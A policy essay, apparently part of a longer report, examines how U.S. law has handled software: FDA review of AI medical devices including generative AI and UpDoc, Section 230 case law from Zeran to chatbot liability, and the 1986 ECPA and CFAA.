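| General chatbot that a patient asks about insulin | Usually not | Its maker does not offer it for treating disease |

The FDA has moved these boundaries through guidance, without any change in the statute. In 2022 it interpreted the exclusion for doctors' software narrowly, treating a program as a device if it offered one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. On January 6, 2026, it relaxed that position for cases where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, identified two uses in radiology on which the FDA had reversed itself.

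The agency changed its policy on wellness products the same day. In July 2025 it had sent a warning letter to the fitness-band maker WHOOP for offering blood pressure estimates without authorisation. Under the 2026 guidance, a wearable can estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the maker offers the figure only for general wellness and meets certain other conditions. Because guidance is quick to issue and not legally binding, a later FDA could reverse this policy as easily as successive majorities at the FCC reversed each other on broadband.

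### Assessing the firm instead of the product

In July 2017 the FDA began testing a more radical approach in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. Because software changes so often, the agency would assess the company that writes it. Apple, Samsung, Roche and six other firms joined, and FDA staff appraised how each one designed, tested and maintained its software. In the full scheme, a firm that passed could launch and update products with less review but would have to keep monitoring how they performed in use.

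The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how existing law got in the way at nearly every stage:

- The FDA took only nine firms because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires approval from the White House budget office before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more.
- It could not require participants to hand over anything beyond what the device law already demanded. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.
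- It could run live tests only through the De Novo route for new types of device. The rules it writes in a De Novo decision apply to every later device of that type, so terms meant for a trusted firm would have covered its rivals too.

The FDA also tried the method on software it had already reviewed. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that a firm had passed or a full account of the appraisal, but a short summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for those who had not seen the appraisal.

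The FDA concluded that it would need new legislation. At least one expert had warned it of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. But the pilot is weak evidence that the old law kept out a better system, because it never showed that firms with good habits reliably make safe products. This was partly because legal limits left the FDA with too few devices to test the idea properly. An agency in this position can't easily gather the evidence that would persuade a legislature to change the law.

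### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA a narrower tool, which the agency had first proposed in 2019. A company may now include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Under the FDA's guidance, the process works like this:

1. The company describes each change it expects to make, such as retraining its model on images from a new brand of scanner.
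2. It writes a protocol for each change, which covers the data it will use, the tests it will run, the results the new version must achieve and how it will release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and can clear both.
5. When the company makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company releases it, informs users and keeps records, without filing again. If the version fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

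Suppose a cleared tool finds 90% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy X-rays. Its plan lets the company release any retrained version that does at least as well on both measures when tested on images the model has never seen. The company could immediately release a version that scores 93% and 9%. To release one that scores 95% and 14%, which some emergency departments might prefer, it would have to file a new notice and argue that the extra detections justify the extra false alarms.

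Every change must also keep the device within its intended use, so a plan can't turn a tool for collapsed lungs into one for lung cancer.

In December 2025 the FDA cleared a plan for UpDoc, an app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions under a treatment plan their doctor sets. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may add newly approved insulins, translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin, adjust the default blood-sugar target and take readings from new sources. Every update must pass all its automated tests, and imported readings must match hand-entered ones exactly. The app must keep calculating doses by fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

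In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) placed UpDoc, a diabetes app, in the category "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which covers devices that estimate how well a patient's lungs should work. The FDA had already put drug-dose calculators there, including the one UpDoc's maker chose as the app's predicate. The maker tested the software, its security and how easily people could use it, but ran no clinical study for the application. The review took 85 days.

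The 2022 law also stops the plans from lengthening the chains of comparison that caused trouble with hip implants. A later company can use as its predicate only the version the FDA originally cleared, not one since changed under a plan. Small losses from a series of updates therefore can't pass to the next company's product.

Few companies have used the new tool so far. By 2025 about a tenth of newly cleared AI devices came with a plan, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

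### What the FDA has authorised, and on what evidence

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. The agency identifies devices by AI-related terms in their public summaries, so the list probably misses some. MedTech Dive (2026) counted 331 authorisations in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Most of the devices help radiologists read images.

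Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's July 2025 list, 1,195, or 96%, had 510(k) clearance, which is based on comparison with an older product called a predicate, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of cleared AI devices in a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* and found that more than a third descended directly from a device without AI. In radiology, the task the AI performed also changed often along the chain of predicates.

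In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Almost half of the summaries did not state the study design, and more than half gave no sample size. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had data on patient outcomes. Companies had recalled 40 of the devices (5.8%), mostly because of software faults.

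Lee and colleagues looked at 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors, and many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

These figures are less alarming than they may look. A company can often fix a software recall with a download, whereas a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation. The FDA also sees more evidence than it publishes, and stored scans with known diagnoses are a reasonable way to test whether a tool can find a collapsed lung. But these tests don't show whether patients do better when doctors use the tool, and the summaries contain almost no evidence about that. The recall rate is lower than the 11.4% that Everhart and colleagues found for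 510(k) devices in general, but most AI devices are newer, so their faults have had less time to appear.

### Generative AI reaches the FDA's advisers

Change control plans suit products whose makers know roughly what the next version will do. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is less predictable. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question and state false things fluently.

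The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI at its first meeting, in November 2024. RAPS reported that members disagreed about whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the hospitals that use these products should be accountable for them. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. The question is awkward because a system that talks with patients does some of what a doctor does, and American states license doctors.

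In November 2025 the committee discussed digital mental health devices. According to MedTech Dive, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, noted that the FDA had not authorised any AI device for mental health.

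On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It outlines a possible way to review these products, based partly on how medical boards assess doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety. The company would then check it in conditions closer to practice, for instance by running it in the background on real cases while doctors made the decisions.

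The FDA acknowledged in the paper that its usual method of testing software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical for generative AI, because there may be too many of both (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggested grading risk on two scales, how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It also raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observed that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She thought the proposed reviews before sale would fit existing law, but that the FDA might need new powers for the monitoring.

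Many medical companies build on a foundation model, a large general model that another firm develops and updates. A change control plan suits these products poorly, because the device's maker can't describe in advance a change that its supplier hasn't yet decided to make. The FDA included a separate question about such updates in its discussion paper, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The FDA also proposed letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency.

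### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

As of December 2026, whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device depends on how one counts UpDoc's app. UpDoc advertises it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", but a spokesperson for the health department, the FDA's parent body, told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device.

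The public records don't settle this, because they name no language model. They describe only a "Conversation Service" that takes in readings and symptoms by voice or chat. Press reports in 2024 said UpDoc used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, inferred that a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose. The FDA may therefore regard the device as a dose calculator with a new way of entering data. That would explain both statements, though neither side has confirmed it.

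If Innolitics is right, the language model can't invent a dose but could still pass a wrong number to the calculator. If the model recorded a blood-sugar reading of 215 as 115, the reading would look normal, and the calculator would correctly apply its rules to the wrong figure.

In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model, but the tool marks suspected abnormalities and does not write text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). At the end of November, Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received a breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets some companies offer digital health products without prior authorisation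 while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### Health advice from general chatbots

Far more people get health advice from general chatbots than from any product on the FDA's list. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

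That disclaimer has legal weight, because the device definition depends on what the maker intends. If OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, it would need FDA authorisation. Because OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, the same model can give a depressed person the same reply without any review. The 2016 exclusion for recommendations covers only software for health professionals, so general chatbots are outside the FDA's reach mainly because their makers say they are not medical products.

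The FDA could try to prove a medical purpose from other evidence, such as advertising that features patients or a product design that invites people to upload test results. It has not done so with the large general chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

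There is a reasonable case for not regulating general chatbots. A law that covered every source of health advice would include search engines and library books, and many people who ask a chatbot can't easily reach a doctor. But unlike a book, a chatbot can question a patient about symptoms, interpret the answers and recommend what to do. The law also gives companies an incentive to avoid narrow medical claims, because they must prove that a product does a medical task well only if they promise that it does. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told the same publication that most medical uses of generative AI are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

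### A useful layer, or one that covers only narrow tools

After the 2024 advisers' meeting, the device manufacturers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

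AdvaMed has a good argument for narrow tools. The FDA identified the trouble with updates and proposed a remedy in 2019, and Congress had passed a law by the end of 2022, which is fast compared with the 42 years that radio auctions took. Congress added the plans to the 1976 system without weakening the old rules for other devices, and it closed off the obvious abuse of predicates. This layering worked, although companies have been slow to adopt the plans.

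It did nothing about products with no fixed use, because a company has to apply before it can have a plan. The most capable systems stay outside the law through drift, since the definition has not changed while the products outside it can now do more of a doctor's work. AdvaMed's view that current powers suffice is persuasive for a generative device that a company brings to the FDA, and the discussion paper shows how the agency might review one. AdvaMed's argument doesn't help with a chatbot whose maker never applies.

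Calling this lock-in would be premature, because nobody has yet written a definition that covers risky medical advice from general models but not ordinary information. The FDA has been slow to help find one. In 2022 it told Congress that software needed a new legal framework, but did not draft one. In 2024 Congress's auditors recommended that the FDA identify the specific changes in law it needed to oversee AI devices, and Congress has since ordered a report on the agency's powers to monitor them after sale. The FDA still said its 2026 discussion paper was not meant to address whether it would need new legal authority.

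Firms that benefit from the current legal definition of a medical device are already defending it. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the agency to keep software that doesn't meet that definition out of any new framework. The Chamber is right under current law, because the FDA can't widen the definition through guidance. Its comments drew on the views of foundation model developers, who would have the most to lose if Congress widened the definition.

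## Court rulings that an industry is built on: early internet law

The FDA can publish new guidance when an old definition stops fitting. No American agency has done this for Section 230 of the Communications Act, the main law on what people post online. Congress passed Section 230 in the same 1996 act as the broadband definitions. Brannon and Gallo (2021) noted in *Congressional Approaches on Section 230 and Related Legislation* that most federal agencies don't regulate internet content companies as a class. Judges have therefore worked out what Section 230 means through individual lawsuits.

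Path dependence through the courts often starts with a short statute that answers a narrow question. The first appeals court to interpret it must choose a narrow or a broad reading before anyone knows what the industry will become. If it chooses the broad one, other courts tend to follow, and investors fund businesses that would be riskier under the narrow one. An agency could revise its reading after watching the results for five years, but a court can reconsider only when somebody brings the right case, and by then a reversal would disrupt many companies.

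An agency came closest to issuing a rule on Section 230 in 2020, when the Commerce Department, on President Trump's instruction, asked the FCC to interpret the law. The FCC's chairman said in October that he would do so, but he dropped the plan in January 2021. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to such a rule.

### Two bulletin boards

Before 1996, American defamation law distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints even if the editor did not know the statement was there, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book.

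Courts reached opposite results for two early online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued over remarks in a newsletter that CompuServe carried. An outside contractor ran the forum where the newsletter appeared, and CompuServe did not review the text before it went up. A federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and dismissed the claims because CompuServe had no reason to know about the remarks.

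Prodigy, a rival, advertised itself as a family service. An anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued. In May 1995 a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, he relied on Prodigy's automatic screening software and on its "Board Leaders", who removed messages that broke the guidelines. Users were posting about 60,000 messages a day, far more than the company could read. (Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

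A service that did not review users' posts was therefore legally safer than one that removed the worst posts and missed some. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to reverse the Prodigy ruling, and the House passed it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995.

### What Congress wrote and what Zeran added

The main provision of Section 230, which is 26 words long, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Neither provision affects federal criminal law or copyright.

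Nobody disputes that Section 230 overruled the Prodigy decision. The harder question was whether a service could be liable for a post after a victim reported it. That question came up in *Zeran v. America Online* (Wilkinson, 1997), the first appeals ruling on the law.

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a notice on an AOL bulletin board offering T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with the notice. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove it, but new ones kept appearing. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and he couldn't change his number because he ran his business from home. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the notices.

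Zeran argued that Congress had used only the word "publisher" in Section 230, so the old rule for distributors survived and AOL became liable once he had called to complain about the posts. His reading would have kept the CompuServe ruling and overridden only the Prodigy one.

Chief Judge Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, rejected the argument that Section 230 left distributor liability in place. He reasoned that defamation law treats everyone who takes part in spreading a libel as a publisher, and that a distributor is a publisher held to a more lenient standard. He also thought that liability after notice would defeat the purpose of the section, because services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

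An example with invented numbers illustrates his second point. Suppose a post earns a site one cent, a proper legal check costs $100, and one complaint in twenty is justified and would cost the site $10,000 in court. Ignoring a complaint then costs 1/20 × $10,000 = $500 on average, checking it costs $100, and deleting the post costs one cent. The site therefore deletes every post that draws a complaint, although nineteen in twenty of them are lawful.

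FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* disputes all of this, and finds it ironic that Wilkinson saw a broad free-speech aim in a law Congress wrote to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas made the best textual objection in 2020. Under the provision on good-faith removal, no service "shall be held liable". He wrote that Congress could have used the same phrase in the main provision if it had wanted to end every kind of liability for users' posts. Zeran probably had the better case on the text, but Wilkinson had the better argument about consequences, at least for a service with millions of posts and no cheap way to judge them.

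### Why the reading lasted

The Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal in 1998. Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010), lawyers at the firm that had represented AOL, wrote that courts across the country had consistently followed the appeals court's ruling. Facebook, Yelp, YouTube and Twitter all started between 2004 and 2006, when the broad reading was already settled. A site that published strangers' opinions of restaurants could expect to win a libel suit over them before the expensive exchange of documents and testimony.

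The rulings hurt people in Zeran's position. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend impersonated him on a dating app and sent more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. He and others sent Grindr about a hundred complaints. The courts dismissed his suit, largely under Section 230.

Two comparisons suggest that the industry could have operated under a rule based on notice. Section 230 never covered copyright, and in 1998 Congress let copyright owners demand the removal of infringing copies and protected sites that comply. YouTube grew under that system. The European Union adopted a similar rule for all illegal content in 2000, and the same companies operate there.

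But the copyright system has also borne out part of Wilkinson's prediction. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found that nearly 30% of the removal requests they examined were of questionable validity. The problem would probably be worse with defamation complaints, because a site can compare a video with the original but can't easily find out whether a restaurant gave somebody food poisoning.

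Congress has mostly added exceptions to Section 230 and left its central 26 words unchanged. In 2018 it let victims of sex trafficking sue websites in some cases, and Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days. In May 2025 it required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

### When sites began to rank and recommend

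AOL's bulletin boards showed every user the same messages, but modern platforms choose what each user sees, and people have sued over those choices since about 2015.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the families of people attacked by Hamas in Israel argued that Facebook's algorithms had put Hamas's posts in front of likely supporters. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred the claim. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook conveys its own message when it suggests a friend or a group.

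The Supreme Court heard its first Section 230 case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, in 2023, 27 years after the law passed. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris, blamed YouTube's recommendations. At the hearing, Justice Kagan remarked that she and her colleagues were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet". The Court did not decide whether Section 230 protected the recommendations. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided the same day, it held that running a recommendation system open to everyone did not amount to knowingly helping a terrorist attack, and the Gonzalez family's claim failed for much the same reason.

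The Third Circuit took the opposite view from the Second Circuit in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's feed had shown a ten-year-old, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from two months earlier whose majority described a platform's selection of posts as its own expression. They reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own speech, it is not information from another provider. They suggested that they might have ruled differently if the girl had searched for the video herself.

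This reasoning also covers ordinary moderation, because a platform that removes some posts and keeps others is making a selection. If every selection is the platform's own speech, a site that moderates is again worse off than one that doesn't, which is the problem Congress was trying to fix. Judges could avoid that by counting only personal recommendations as the platform's speech, but nothing in the 26 words makes that distinction. Mike Masnick's blog Techdirt takes the defenders' side in *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026). According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the Fourth Circuit and a New York appeals court rejected the Third Circuit's approach in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling.

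Other plaintiffs now sue over the product rather than the posts, arguing that endless feeds and weak age checks harm children whatever the posts contain. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable on such a theory, and in April the highest court in Massachusetts let a similar suit by the state go ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). Medill, Northwestern University's news service, reported that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children. Meta has asked the California judge to set aside the verdict there, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to what other people posted and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The central disagreement in all these cases is whether the harm comes from the product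 or the posts, and it has no clear answer because a feed cannot addict anyone without posts.

### An immunity that turned out to be a defence

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, weakened Section 230's protection even for companies entitled to it. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) arose from thousands of lawsuits over social media and young people. A trial judge had refused to dismiss many of the claims, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately. It could do so only if Section 230 gave it a right to avoid trial, rather than just a defense against liability.

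Meta cited Section 230's provision that no "cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges replied that the House bill had not contained this provision, and that the congressional committee that added it had described its changes as minor. They also admitted that their court had used "immunity" loosely for years, sometimes for protection from suit and sometimes for protection from liability, without having to decide which was correct. They decided that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability, as another appeals court had in 2016. A platform that loses an early motion must therefore now usually go through the whole case before it can appeal.

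Platform lawyers had relied on the looser usage. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the section's real value was always in ending weak cases as early as possible. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes the same point for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and adds that Meta can afford long lawsuits, while small hosts can't and will delete posts instead. This worry is fair but somewhat overstated, because trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, and the ruling affects only cases where they refuse.

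### Whose words does a chatbot produce?

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that someone else provided. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, it is hard to identify another provider, because the user typed only a question and no page in the training data contained the accusation. The company that built and runs the model appears responsible "in part" for creating the words, which is enough to meet the statute's definition of a content provider.

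Most people who have considered the point agree. They include Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at the Gonzalez hearing, according to GZERO Media.

There is a respectable argument the other way, since a language model recombines text that other people wrote, at someone else's request, and courts have long protected search engines that show extracts from web pages. Judges also tend to ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In a 2008 case, a flatmate-finding site lost its protection for a form that made users state preferences about sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for an open comments box. By that test, a chatbot that accurately repeats a libel from a newspaper has a better claim to protection than one that invents a libel.

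| What appears on the screen | Does Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|
| A customer's review on a restaurant site | Yes |
| The same review, pushed to a user by an algorithm | Yes in the Second and Fourth Circuits; not always in the Third |
| A gap where the platform's AI removed a post | Yes, according to a California trial court in *Ryan v. X* (2024) |
| An advertisement that the platform's AI rewrote for a customer | Depends on the facts, according to California trial courts in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) |
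| A chatbot's accurate extract from a named web page | Perhaps |
| A chatbot's invented accusation | Probably not |

This section's account of the rulings on platforms' AI tools comes from Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), which in August still described generative AI as an issue the courts had not settled.

The chatbot cases so far have mostly avoided Section 230. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, for negligence and for selling a defective product. The company's main defence was that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this defence at such an early stage, and found it plausible that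 the company owed users a duty of care because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in May 2025, without relying on Section 230. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law and held that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI had not been negligent, because of its efforts to reduce errors.

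Quinn Emanuel concludes that AI developers face more risk from claims about design than from the kind of claim Section 230 blocks. That seems right. Chatbots are now roughly where bulletin boards were in 1995, with a few conflicting trial rulings and no appeals decision. The first appeals court to decide the question could have as much influence as Wilkinson did.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals to end Section 230 were on the table in 2026:

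- The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), from Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, would repeal the section two years after becoming law. Five Republicans and five Democrats introduced it.
- Representative Harriet Hageman's bill would end the section after December 31, 2026. It had no cosponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* (2026).
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would adopt Graham's two-year deadline and require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent foreseeable harm, Roll Call (2026) reported.

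None of these bills had reached a vote by the spring, and any that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In November some senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*), but a safety measure is much easier to attach than a repeal.

Hageman argues that Congress should never grant broad protection without an expiry date, because technology will always move faster than government. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Sen. Dick Durbin's office, instead presents an expiry date for Section 230 as a way to let people harmed online sue. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, nobody has agreed on a replacement because Democrats mostly want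 changes that would make platforms remove more content, while Republicans want platforms to remove less. A sunset clause lets both parties vote for the same bill and settle that disagreement later.

Congress could reach the deadline without an agreement, as it did with the FCC's auction power in 2023. That lapse delayed some phone licences, but this one would return every website to the law of 1995, and nobody knows exactly what that law would now require. Senators of both parties seemed hesitant about repeal at a hearing in March, according to Tech Policy Press, probably for that reason.

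A smaller proposal also failed in 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley tried to pass a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Fortune, 2025). Hawley's bill covered any claim involving a service's use of generative AI, so it could have applied to a site that only used AI to find and remove abuse. A version limited to text the AI wrote would be harder to oppose.

### Two laws from 1986

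Congress passed two other computer laws ten years before Section 230, and both became poorly suited to later technology. They differ from Section 230 mainly because hardly anyone had built a business that relied on the old interpretation of them.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act set rules for police who want someone's email. For a message in storage for 180 days or less, they needed a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime. For anything older, a subpoena or a lesser court order was enough. When storage was expensive, services held mail briefly until the customer collected it, so a message left for six months looked like abandoned property. In 2004 Google began offering a free gigabyte with every Gmail account, and people stopped deleting their mail. In a clear example of drift, most of a person's private correspondence then fell under the weaker rule,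 though no legislator had chosen that.

A court largely fixed the rule that let investigators obtain email more than 180 days old without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the constitution's ban on unreasonable searches requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. The large email companies then insisted on warrants nationwide. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the 180-day line had no principled basis, and in 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to remove it. The Senate never voted on the bill, partly because civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can't obtain warrants, wanted another way to get email.

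The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to access a computer without permission or to exceed authorized access, which means using permitted access to obtain information one is "not entitled so to obtain". The act first protected mainly government and bank computers, but in 1996 Congress extended it to practically every machine on the internet. Some appeals courts then held that breaking an employer's policy or a website's terms could violate the act.

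Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000, not knowing that the offer was part of an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett wrote that the offence covers people who enter files or databases that are closed to them, not people who misuse ones that are open to them. The government's reading would have made it a crime for employees to read the news on an office computer.

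The Court took 35 years to settle the phrase's meaning, yet the change disrupted very little. Prosecutors and some employers lost a useful legal tool, but no industry had relied on terms-of-service violations being crimes. Overruling *Zeran* would be much more disruptive because an industry has relied on it, which has little to do with whether its reading was the better one.

Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when an AI agent enters a computer system, the hacking law treats a person, not the software, as the one accessing it. Courts still have to work out who that person is, and it may be the developer, the user or the company running the agent.

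### Easterbrook's horse and Lessig's reply

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued at a conference on internet law that the field was not a distinct subject. His talk, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, compared it to a course that collected every case about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them. Students would learn more, he said, from studying contracts, property and injuries in general. He added that mistakes in legislation are common, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward". He wanted legislators to clarify existing rules, create property rights where none exist, make bargaining easier, and otherwise let people sort things out.

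Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that law, social norms, prices and architecture (the way the physical world is built) all control behaviour. Online, the architecture is code, which companies can rewrite. A shopkeeper could see that a customer was twelve, but the operator of a 1990s website could not, so the same ban on selling pornography to children worked in shops but failed online. Lawmakers who left the general rule alone would in effect be accepting whatever the programmers had chosen. Lessig thought they could often do better by requiring a change in the code.

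A later case against Prodigy supports Easterbrook. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), an impostor had sent messages in a teenager's name. New York's highest court held that Prodigy was not their publisher under ordinary defamation law, even though the company reserved the right to screen messages, and saw no need to decide whether Section 230 applied. New York had largely corrected the 1995 mistake through general law in four and a half years. Congress could not have known this would happen when it passed Section 230, and other states might have taken longer.

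The history of email privacy supports Lessig, because without the 1986 act the police would have faced no clear limit on reading stored messages until *Warshak*, 24 years later. The lawsuits over addictive feeds also support him because they target code, but the plaintiffs rely on negligence and product liability, the general law Easterbrook recommended. These cases suggest that Easterbrook's advice works best where courts can reach the question, and Section 230 has often prevented them from doing so.

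### Section 230 as an adaptable rule

Defenders of the section can point out that it has outlived nearly every technology Congress had in mind. It assigns responsibility according to who provided the information, and it mentions no bulletin boards or modems. The same 26 words have covered review sites, online marketplaces, Wikipedia and social networks, none of which had to apply for a licence or join a list of approved products. Judges have also adjusted it without new legislation, for example by allowing claims about a product's design. The section is well drafted compared with the radio licences or the definition of an autodialler.

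Critics answer that the adjustments came very late, and that injured people had to keep losing cases until some court changed its position. Herrick lost 22 years after Zeran, on much the same complaint. The result now depends on where the case is heard, since a recommendation that could send TikTok to trial in Philadelphia is protected in New York.

Section 230 as a whole is not a proven case of lock-in. Removal on notice, the alternative with the longest record, seriously restricts lawful speech, and people who know both systems well still disagree about which is better. Wilkinson's choice was defensible in 1997 and still is for ordinary posts.

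One part of Wilkinson's legacy looks fixable. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court let Yelp leave up reviews that a court had already ordered their author to remove as defamatory. Yelp did not have to guess whether the complaint was justified, although the author had not contested the case and some people obtain such orders by fraud. In 2020 Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, proposed requiring large platforms to remove material a court has found illegal. That rule would have avoided most of the over-deletion Wilkinson feared, at modest cost, but Congress has not passed it.

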